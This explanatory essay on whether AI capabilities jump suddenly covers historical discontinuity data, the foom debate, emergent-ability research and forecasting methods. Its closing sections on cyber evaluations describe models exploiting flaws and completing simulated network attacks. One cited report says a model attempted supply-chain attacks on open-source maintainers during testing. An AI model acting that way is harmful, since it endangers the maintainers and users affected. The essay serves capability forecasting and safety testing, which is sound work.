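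In AI Impacts' data, features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, jumped more often than measures closer to what the product is for. The 16 trends in product features contained 73 of the 88 jumps of any size, while the six trends in product performance contained two, neither of them large. One likely reason is that many people work steadily on whatever customers pay for, while a feature can be neglected until one ambitious engineer takes an interest. Dangerous abilities in AI may behave more like neglected features, since few developers set out to improve them for their own sake, but nobody has tested this.

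### AI Impacts' judgement on AI

In a separate assessment, last revised in May 2020, AI Impacts reported that it knew of no compelling reason to think a large jump was more likely in AI than in technology generally, where the rate is very low. It called the question open and noted that many people who had thought about it disagreed. It examined each argument for a jump by asking whether the argument described something special about AI or something many ordinary technologies share.

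One argument for a jump in AI is that AI could improve AI research, which would improve AI further. AI Impacts answered that feedback loops are common and rarely run fast enough to dominate everything else, so anyone who makes this argument must explain why this one would. Another argument is that a developer can copy a finished system onto thousands of machines, but this is true of all software, and the copies normally replace slightly worse software already running on those machines. A third is that intelligence might depend on one simple idea that somebody will suddenly find. Inventors have found many simple ideas before, and jumps have still been rare.

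The argument from uneven skills is closer to the bottleneck argument. A self-driving car has to be good enough at every part of driving before it is allowed on the road, so by then it may be far better than people at some parts, such as noticing cyclists. Cycling could become much safer as soon as such cars arrive. AI Impacts replied that people usually start using a machine's strong skills early by combining them with human ones, as drivers did with computer navigation. It admitted that this does not always work, because a driver cannot use a computer's speed while steering by hand.

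Payoff thresholds matter most for safety testing. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second, and today's guns manage 100. Manufacturers would spend up to almost a hundred times as much per gun to reach that speed. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would barely jump. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, and then a nuclear bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But the bombs were not clearly cheaper for the same destruction.

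This is a good reason to expect smooth progress in economic value, but a weak one to expect smooth progress in danger. The bullet's speed still jumps, as AI Impacts acknowledged, and the danger to the person being shot at depends on that speed. The argument also requires manufacturers to know where the threshold is and to want to cross it. An AI company trying to build a better office assistant may pass the threshold at which its system can steal passwords, without anyone having invested in advance to reach it.

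The historical cases also include thresholds that produced large jumps. Grace counts the first non-stop Atlantic flight as one. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could reach 30 miles an hour, about the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only slightly faster than the ships. But aircraft could not fly the necessary 1,600 miles until 1919, and they got faster in the meantime. When their range was long enough, the speed record for crossings rose about fourfold at once. The record had not reflected sixteen years of progress in aircraft speed because range was the bottleneck.

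Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern in 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is travelling at thousands of miles an hour when it starts coasting. The first one to cross an ocean was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace thinks someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this.

AI Impacts also drew its low base rate from older evidence than Grace's. Its assessment mentions about five verified jumps of more than ten years, while Grace counted fifteen robust ones. Her figures still give only about one large robust jump per thousand years of a trend, so the conclusion might well still hold with her count. Both documents predate the language models that people now worry about.

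### Steeper curves

In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought that the debate was about the wrong thing. He focused on differences between systems rather than on a single system suddenly leaping as it learned. Different teams build systems in different ways, he argued, and each system improves along its own curve. Some curves are very steep at the start. A search engine, for example, improves enormously between not working and working a little. He expected that a new system would sometimes surpass all human knowledge of a subject within an afternoon of being switched on.

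Grace replied that by "discontinuity" she had always meant one system doing much better than the one before it. A leap during a system's training mattered to her only if it made the finished system discontinuously better than its predecessor.

Grace and Soares disagreed less than they seemed to, because the fast-improving new system Soares described would count as a jump on Grace's measure. They still disagreed about how often such systems appear, and her historical data partly support him. Aircraft and rockets were new kinds of machine that improved faster than the ships and planes they overtook. But they improved over years, in public, so observers had time to see them coming. Soares expected an AI system to improve this sharply within hours. In that case, extrapolating from the scores of finished systems would give no warning, and testers would have to look for the improvement while the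 new system was still in training.

### Two readings of AlphaGo Zero

Soares's example came from the board game Go. In October 2017 Google's DeepMind laboratory introduced AlphaGo Zero, which reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. Earlier versions had learned from expert human games and used separate neural networks to propose moves and judge positions. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and combined both tasks in a single network.

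Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of a long argument with Hanson about "foom", their word for an AI gaining ability so fast that it leaves the rest of the world behind. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson thought rapid gains were unlikely because an AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialised components from different companies. Yet DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and ended up with a simpler program that played better. In about two years, computers had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond any human. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed game that suits self-play, that AlphaGo is not a general AI, and that he would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

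Hanson replied that a single large event should not much change estimates of how often large events occur, just as one big earthquake is little evidence about the distribution of earthquakes. Two big advances in a row would have been stronger evidence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, he accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, meaning an unusually large single advance, but thought it was consistent with seventy years of progress in computing. He also expected human-level AI to be at least a century away. That looks far too slow now, but he could still be right about how often large advances occur.

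Yudkowsky had asked what could change Hanson's mind before the world ended. Hanson proposed looking at citations. They are distributed in nearly the same way in most fields, but if progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share. This can be checked, but citations reflect what researchers find useful to mention, and a company can make a large advance without publishing it. Hanson also noted that citations might follow a paper's rank within its field, in which case every field would look equally lumpy regardless of its actual progress.

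Hanson's statistical argument is stronger, because one game cannot settle how often large advances happen. Yudkowsky's observation about the design still matters for testing, because a tester who had tracked AlphaGo's separate networks would have found that the new version no longer had them. The jump may also have been less abrupt than the dates suggest. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay defending gradual progress, points out that it looks much smaller when plotted against learning effort than against calendar time. However, people outside the laboratory still have to prepare in calendar time.

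### From centuries to months

AI Impacts found a large jump in a third of the trends it studied, but it went looking for jumps, so that share is a loose upper limit for similar technologies. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere used a less selective sample of fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged each mostly by reading its article. Twelve seemed to have had a big jump. He guessed that a third of those would hold up under closer study, which would leave about 8% of technologies with a large robust jump. That figure is probably nearer the truth for technology in general, but it depends on one person's impressions. He put the figure for AI at perhaps 30% and said he had not reached it in a principled way.

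The record helps even less with the question of parts and wholes. Most of the jumps were in measures of finished products, and the researchers did not also track each product's components. Grace wondered whether trends become smoother as they depend on more parts, as we would expect if averaging over many parts smooths progress. She left the question open, but noted that the eight trends closest to basic physics, where there should be few parts to average, were not especially jumpy.

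The biggest difficulty is that jumps are measured in years of progress, and a year of progress is far larger for AI than it was for Victorian warships. In 1858, a ship about 4% above the trend would have counted as ten years ahead, enough for a moderate jump. AISI's February 2026 figure for cyber tasks is one doubling in task length every 4.7 months, so ten years is more than 25 doublings, or a factor of about 48 million. To count as a moderate jump, a model would have to go straight from tasks that take an expert an hour to tasks that take about 48 million hours.

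A commenter on Sempere's post similarly calculated that if a government had secretly spent a trillion dollars on an AI project while the leading companies were spending about $100 million on theirs, the government would have been slightly less than four years ahead. AI Impacts' method would not count that lead as a jump, nor Claude Mythos Preview's lead of about seven months over the cyber trend. Either could leave a safety team that needs a year to prepare without enough time.

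## Training experiments on how skills combine

The historical studies mostly followed finished products and rarely tracked their parts. Researchers can study language models more closely by training many small ones, saving checkpoints during training, and testing each checkpoint for single skills and for combinations of them.

The dispute over sudden gains in these models began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which listed dozens of abilities that appeared abruptly as models grew. Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. One test mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and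 Google's LaMDA did below 68 billion.

Experts could also misread a large model's failure. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture was the cause and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the changes they had suggested.

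### One sum, two scores

Some of these jumps come from how testers score answers. For example, a model adding 48,217 and 36,958 might forget one carry and answer 85,165 instead of 85,175. It would get no credit under exact-match scoring but four points out of five under digit-by-digit scoring.

If a model has the same chance of getting each digit of a five-digit sum right, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole sum right is that chance raised to the fifth power. As models grow and the share of correct digits rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct sums rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A short test exaggerates the effect, because a model that gets half its digits right would score zero on 20 questions more than half of the time.

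The same arithmetic applies to the well-known case of three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the usual accuracy figures as 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion, and 80% for one with 175 billion. If each answer has three independent digits, the models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. Model size roughly doubles in the first step and grows more than thirteenfold in the second, so digit accuracy rose by about 19 points per doubling in the first step and 13 in the second. On this measure, progress did not speed up.

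Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument in general form and tested it. When they scored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by how many pieces of text would have to change to correct them, the jumps became gradual improvements. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance under exact match. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model assigned its highest probability to the correct option. On tasks where LaMDA had jumped under the second rule, the jumps disappeared when they scored the probabilities themselves.

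Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". But by his own account of exact-match scoring, a model's chance of getting a whole answer right is the product of its chances of getting each token right, so the score rises steeply as per-token accuracy improves.

A jump that comes from how a task is scored can still matter, because many real tasks give no partial credit. If the office assistant gets one digit of a bank account wrong, the supplier does not get paid. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that the measure that matters for policy may be all-or-nothing. Digit scores are better for seeing a gain coming, while exact-match scores are better for judging what a system can do today. Partial credit is easy to define for a sum, which has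 a known right answer for every digit, but someone testing for a new kind of cyberattack may not know which partial results to count.

### Combining different skills

Although finding each of the five digits of a sum takes much the same skill, most tasks require several different skills. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) tried to work out how fast models learn to use different skills together.

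Arora and Goyal's theory treats each text as the product of a random set of skills. In an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To tell who "they" refers to, a reader needs to know how pronouns work and that councilmen dislike violence. Arora and Goyal imagine testing a model's understanding with a multiple-choice question, such as who feared violence. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on texts that need that skill, and its competence at a set of k skills is its success rate on texts that need all k.

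The theory also depends on how quickly models improve with scale. Developers train models to predict the next word, and a model's *loss* measures how badly it does so. Some loss is unavoidable, because the writer could have chosen a different word. The rest is the model's error. According to Google DeepMind's measurements of its Chinchilla models, increasing both the parameters and the training data tenfold cuts this error roughly in half. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on the comprehension questions fall at the same rate.

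They use the mathematics of random graphs to prove that competence at sets of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) explain in *Skill Neologisms* that, by this result, a model scaled up tenfold is as good at 2k skills together as the smaller one was at k. A simplified calculation shows why halving the error has this effect. If a model fails at each skill in 4% of the texts that need it, it understands about 85% of texts that need four skills. Halving that failure rate to 2% lets it understand about the same share of texts that need eight.

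The training data cannot contain most of these combinations. Ten thousand skills make more than 400 trillion sets of four, while the large training set that the theory uses as an example has a trillion words. A model that is competent at even a tenth of the sets must have learned to combine skills it never saw together. If this is right, a developer cannot rule out a dangerous combination just because the training data had no example of it.

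However, the result is an average over randomly drawn combinations, so any particular combination could appear much earlier or later. The theory is also about understanding text, and carrying out a long task requires more than that.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a test. The evaluator picks k skills at random from a list of N and asks the model for a text that uses them all. A list of 100 skills gives 75 million sets of five, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a text like the one it has to write. Yu and colleagues tried a version on popular chatbots, and the results were broadly what they had expected, with some surprises. The method suits the theory well because a tester can raise k until the model fails. But popular chatbots differ in much besides size, so comparing them cannot confirm the tenfold rule. That would take models of different sizes trained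 in the same way.

Berthon and colleagues studied skills that a model acquires after its main training. They left the model unchanged and trained a few new vocabulary items for each skill, which users can insert into a prompt like words. When they put separately trained items into the same prompt, the model combined the skills without training on the combination. This worked on artificial exercises with strings of digits and on Skill-Mix. Earlier research suggests that such items can only teach skills fairly close to what the model already knows. Even so, a list of tested skills that is complete when a model is released can soon become incomplete, and each new skill may combine with all the old ones.

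### Jumps that survive a finer score

Some jumps remain even with finer scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports testing saved checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. The researchers measured the share of correct answers, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the error in all its probabilities. All three began to improve only after the model's loss on ordinary text had fallen below a certain point. Snell and colleagues saw the same pattern on MMLU and on a test of common sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody can yet say in general which ones reflect real changes inside the model.

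Chance seems to be part of the explanation. Every training run begins with a *seed*, a number that fixes the model's random starting values and the order of its training examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not, with few in between. The most typical model's score jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful models and the average score rose gradually. With the same data and settings, one seed could give a smooth curve across sizes and another a sudden jump. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error.

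They found a similar split in real language models. They took a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, reset its top layer to random values 80 times, and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, the copies split into two groups. One scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The other still scored near zero because it could not answer in the required format, a bottleneck that hid whatever those copies knew about the subjects. When questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, all 80 copies scored around chance or better. A model three times larger did so reliably at 10%.

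Large developers cannot afford to train a frontier model 80 times. If 30% of runs at some size would acquire a dangerous ability, a developer that trains one model will probably not see it, and another company might get it from a run of the same size. Zhao and colleagues also found that some runs succeeded at sizes well below the size at which most did. The lack of an ability in a single model is therefore weak evidence about whether models of its size can have it.

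Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when it gains an ability. They used the open Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They had ten training runs at each size, each with a different seed, and checkpoints every 1,000 steps over 143,000 steps of training. In one task, the model read the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned this, but some smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In the run they examined closely, the probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

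The jumps coincided with changes in the model's *attention heads*, the components that determine which earlier words it draws on at each point. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one focused on the previous item, and another found the earlier point in the sequence to copy from.

To test whether these patterns caused the jump, the researchers copied them from the first checkpoint that had the ability into the one just before it and changed nothing else. They copied the patterns for one head at a time, then copied them together for the 16 heads that helped most. The older checkpoint could then do most of what the newer one could. It had already learned nearly everything else the task required, and a few missing patterns had held it back. But the researchers could not have used this method to predict the jump, because the patterns came from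 a model that already had the ability.

The researchers got a clearer result from an artificial task. The model was given 16 binary digits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on three of the originals. Its overall error stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply. The drop they examined came when the model learned which three digits one output depended on. When they supplied the right attention pattern from the start, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. Another architecture, MLP-Mixer, was about ten times better at learning the pattern. This is only one artificial task, but it suggests that a change of design could remove a bottleneck that years of scaling had only eased.

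Krakauer and colleagues argue that in physics and biology, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a simpler description at a higher level can replace the details. For example, engineers can describe a flowing liquid by its pressure and total mass without following each molecule. This reorganisation need not be abrupt, so they object to calling an ability "emergent" merely because a benchmark score jumps or because nobody trained the model for it, both common uses of the word. They list five signs of emergence: a new organisation that appears with scale, rapid change such as a phase transition, compressed internal representations, new basic elements for encoding regularities, and the use of abilities from one task in another.

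Distinguishing surprise, speed and internal reorganisation is useful for safety testing because they can occur separately. A hospital that has to replace its software cares about how quickly a capability appears, whatever happened inside the model. Researchers who want to predict the next jump need to know whether the model reorganised internally, and the attention patterns are evidence that this happens, at least in small models.

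### The order in which skills appear

If a model builds complex abilities from simple ones, the simple ones should appear first. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this with 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. A simple task might be turning "run" into "running", and a composite one turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested open models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about twenty checkpoints each from the first trillion tokens of training.

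The models learned the tasks in much the same order, though some had very different training data. Copying came first, then simple changes to strings, then simple facts and logic, and later arithmetic with several steps. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the average similarity between two models was 0.81, and the least similar pair scored 0.64. The agreement held when the researchers counted a task as learned at a fixed accuracy, such as 80%, but fell substantially when they used a share of each model's own best score.

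In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in three it appeared before both. All three involved picking out the first letter of a word. A tester who waited for every part to pass before testing the whole would have been late in 22 of the 76 cases (29%). Liu and colleagues stress that they decided what the parts were, and that a model might solve the task some other way.

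The researchers also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change during training without using that task's scores. They extracted a numerical summary of the model's internal activity for each task and assumed that tasks with similar summaries would have similar learning curves. When they used all the other tasks, both simple and composite, their predictions were off by 7 to 20 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When they used only the simple tasks, the error rose to between 19 and 32 points. The simple tasks still predicted the shape of the curve fairly well, so the added error was mainly in how high the score would be at a given time.

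The summaries came from prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the method can reconstruct how a model learned a task but cannot forecast an ability that no checkpoint has yet shown.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast when models would gain an ability, using only models that did not yet have it. Fine-tuning a weak model on examples of a task can bring out an ability that would otherwise appear only in a stronger model, and the ability appears earlier when the model sees more examples. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the point at which each version began to succeed. They then extrapolated the curve to the few examples that fit into an ordinary prompt, and predicted the loss at which a model without fine-tuning would gain the ability.

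Larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, had already learned the tasks, so the researchers could check their forecasts on four standard tests. Every forecast was within 0.1 nats (a unit of loss) of the true point. They then removed the strongest of the small checkpoints to see how early the method would still work.

| Test | What it covers | How much more computing the first successful model had used |
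|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday common sense | 1.9 times |

A developer that uses ten times as much computing for each new generation would need a longer lead than this. For abilities that have already appeared, by contrast, OpenAI has reported predicting later performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing. The method was also sometimes erratic. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise.

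The researchers also made a forecast that they could not check. On APPS, a difficult programming test, the three Llama 2 models solved almost nothing, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16%. Fine-tuning results suggested that a model of the same kind would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The predicted gap in loss was about 0.15 nats. At that size, an error of 0.1 nats would change the predicted model size by a factor of perhaps two or three, yet the researchers would still have counted the forecast as a success.

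Another approach is to watch a single training run for signs that an ability is about to appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for the ability to copy a pattern from earlier in a text, using models with only two layers on a single consumer graphics card. An attention head that looks at the previous word forms shortly before this ability appears, so Howe used its formation as the warning sign. In 30 runs that differed only in their seeds, the warning came a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of the length of training. The overall loss gave only about 50 steps of warning.

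Howe then fixed his forecasting rule in advance and applied it to new runs. With a wider model and less repetition in the data, the ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in all ten runs. With a different artificial language, it did so in nine of ten. But when he halved the learning rate or the batch size, the gap between the alarm and the ability more than doubled. He replaced the fixed gap with a proportional rule, which predicted that the ability would appear at about 1.19 times the step count of the alarm. This rule was correct in all five new runs.

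He also trained models that could never acquire the ability, to see whether the alarm would go off anyway. In one artificial language, the previous-word head was useful for another purpose, and the alarm went off in all ten of these runs. There were no false alarms when he also required a slight improvement in copying at the same time. This is a stricter test than most warning signs get, but it depends on knowing which internal part comes first. Howe acknowledges that nobody knows this for most worrying abilities, and that frontier developers train only one model at a time and have no blocked copies for comparison.

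### From small models to frontier systems

Results from small models can mislead even about the ordinary loss, which is much easier to predict than abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on a model of 268 million. The fit depended mostly on how thoroughly they searched for good training settings. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, no regular curve was visible. A rough one appeared with 64, and it was accurate only with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of settings, as the share of settings that came close to the best result rose from 8% at 4 million parameters to 28% at 134 million.

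The researchers' estimates from separate samples of 128 runs agreed near the sizes they had measured, but disagreed widely when they extended their curves far beyond those sizes. They still think small experiments are worthwhile, partly because a single run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. They think small experiments can show which of two designs is better, but that researchers should be careful about relying on exact values from the far end of an extended curve.

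Abilities are harder to predict than loss. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. They also rely on a finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities only if they are trained on the same data. A developer that adds more code or biology papers to its next training set therefore cannot use its earlier models to predict which abilities will appear at a given loss.

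The small experiments are most convincing as counterexamples to the claim that abilities must improve smoothly because the overall loss does, since some Pythia models gained an ability between two neighbouring checkpoints. Model size matters little for that purpose, but it matters a great deal for estimating how often such jumps happen in frontier models, or how large they are. For example, the variation between seeds shrank as models grew. Simple copying is probably routine for any large model, but an ability at the limit of what a frontier model can learn might still depend on chance. Testing that directly would require many frontier training runs.

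The tasks are a bigger limitation than the size of the models. Liu and colleagues' composite tasks mostly chain two or three operations, while AISI's simulated corporate attack has 32 steps and requires an agent to act, read the result and recover from mistakes. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. They also note that a model trained in a substantially different way might not have the same abilities at the same loss.

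Frontier developers could measure some of these errors themselves. A company that has already trained a large model could use a smaller one, trained on the same data, to forecast which abilities the large model should have, then compare the forecast with the large model's test results. This would give an error rate at the scale of frontier models, including for tasks with many steps. The cost would be mostly fine-tuning and testing, because both models already exist.

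## Tests of single skills against tests of whole tasks

The composite tasks in the training experiments mostly had two or three steps, while an attack on a company's network can take dozens of steps over hours or days. Cybersecurity is the best field for comparing tests of single skills with tests of whole tasks, because testers have measured many of the same models on both.

### AISI's challenges and its simulated network

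AISI tests single skills with "capture the flag" challenges. The model gets a small system with a weakness and passes if it retrieves a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each challenge covers one area, such as cryptography or web security. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty. The lowest suits someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the highest typically needs more than ten years of security experience.

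No model could complete an expert challenge before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI tests whole attacks on simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The 32-step range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and begins with the attacker already inside the network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

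The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18. Most of its six-step lead over Opus 4.6 came from the complete runs, though leaving out a model's best runs will always lower its average.

Mythos Preview at first failed the second range, Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so AISI learned little about how it would handle the industrial equipment behind them. An end-to-end test gives little information about skills the system needs only after the point where it fails. A later checkpoint that AISI tested finished the 32-step range in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

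Ten attempts are too few to measure these rates well. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The later checkpoint was probably better, but the change from three to six could be luck.

AISI also set different token limits for the two kinds of test, allowing up to 100 million tokens for each run on a range but only 2.5 million as its standard cap on isolated challenges. It found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. A low cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of isolated task that the best models completed 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

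AISI and the security company Irregular found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A run of 50 million tokens costs only about $10 on average, but repeating such runs over many tasks is expensive.

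### Easy tests or a missing ability

A range might separate models that look alike on isolated challenges because carrying out a long sequence of steps requires an ability that single challenges do not test. Or the challenges may have become too easy to tell strong models apart.

By spring 2026 many of the challenges were too easy. The Decoder reported that every leading model had been solving all of AISI's basic ones since at least February. Even under the 2.5-million-token cap, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five. When AISI removed the cap, success rates became so high that it could no longer calculate what length of task the models could handle, and a much stronger model would have received the same score.

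Epoch AI saw the same thing on public benchmarks. Some people had concluded that GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. But models were scoring close to the maximum on several of the tests they relied on, and some of the results came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The released version then scored well ahead of GPT-5.5 on two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Both tests consist of separate problems that don't require a long attack, so single-skill tests can distinguish strong models if they are hard enough.

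Scores on AISI's expert challenges were still below the maximum, and they agreed fairly well with results on the whole-task test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the challenges, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Opus 4.7 48.6%. The two highest-scoring models were also the first two to finish the 32-step range, which GPT-5.5 had finished in two of its ten attempts at that time.

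But easy tests can't explain the results for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of challenge. On the 32-step range, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the challenges but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. The token limit was not the cause either, because each still matched the same Opus model on the challenges when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens.

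A similar gap appeared in April 2025, when the training company Hack The Box held a contest between AI systems and 403 human teams. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy one-step challenges, roughly matching the humans, but that the humans were far ahead on the final multi-step challenges.

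Both explanations are right, for different models. Easy tests hid the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, while GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro lacked something that the challenges did not measure. AISI can't say what that was. A model may stall because it lacks the security skill for a particular step, or because it loses track of a long plan. Developers could fix a missing skill with a few training examples or a new tool, so the cause affects how long the gap is likely to last.

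### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Epoch AI's index of about fifteen benchmarks mixes tests of single skills with tests of whole attacks. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, though their 90% intervals overlap. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and an Anthropic test on blockchain programs, so the jump appeared in both kinds of test.

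The highest achievable score on these tests is not always 100%. ExploitGym's developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of its 898 flaws can be exploited in the way the test requires, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. A tester who didn't know this might think a model scoring near 65% had plenty of room to improve when it had almost none.

Most of the fifteen benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw, which means using it to make software do something its owner does not allow. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and an attacker needs both. The best models had nearly reached the top score on every test of finding flaws in source code that Epoch AI knew of, so it relied on reports from organisations that had used Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, claimed that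 the newest models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

These reports cannot show a sudden gain in the ability to find flaws, because earlier models were already good at it and spending rose at the same time. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was unclear.

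The two skills also help each other. A reported flaw is only a suspicion until somebody shows that it can be exploited, and human experts have limited time to check. A model that can build the exploit itself can discard many false alarms before the experts see them. Getting better at exploiting flaws can make a model's findings far more useful even if it finds no more flaws than before. Two companies also noticed that Mythos Preview could combine several flaws, each of which would be rated minor on its own, into a serious one.

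By the autumn, models were nearing the maximum score on even the harder tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the test supplies known flaws, the fixes for them and debugging tools. The score also counts what the model achieves over five attempts, and OpenAI warned that some of the flaws might have been in the model's training data. A perfect score therefore does not show that the model can break into any browser on its own.

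### Depth, network size and hints

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RangeFactory*, used software to build tests of whole attacks, assembling ranges from publicly known flaws. Each of their 1,148 ranges has three vulnerable machines, and the attacker must take over each machine to reach the next. They gave each of four models one attempt per range, with a one-hour limit.

The last column below is a forecast from the first machine alone, assuming that all three steps are equally hard and independent.

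| Model | Took over the first machine | Took over all three | Forecast for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 74% | 56% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 63% | 41% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 58% | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 24% | 9% |

Jiang and colleagues stress that between 24.5% and 47% of the runs that took over the first machine failed later. That is a real loss, but it is smaller than we would predict by assuming that every step has the first step's success rate. Kimi K3 got past the first machine in 74% of runs, and then past each of the next two in about 87% of the runs that reached them. Runs that get past the first machine are disproportionately on easy ranges, so the averaging effect probably explains part of the difference. A better forecast would need each model's success rate for each of the three flaws.

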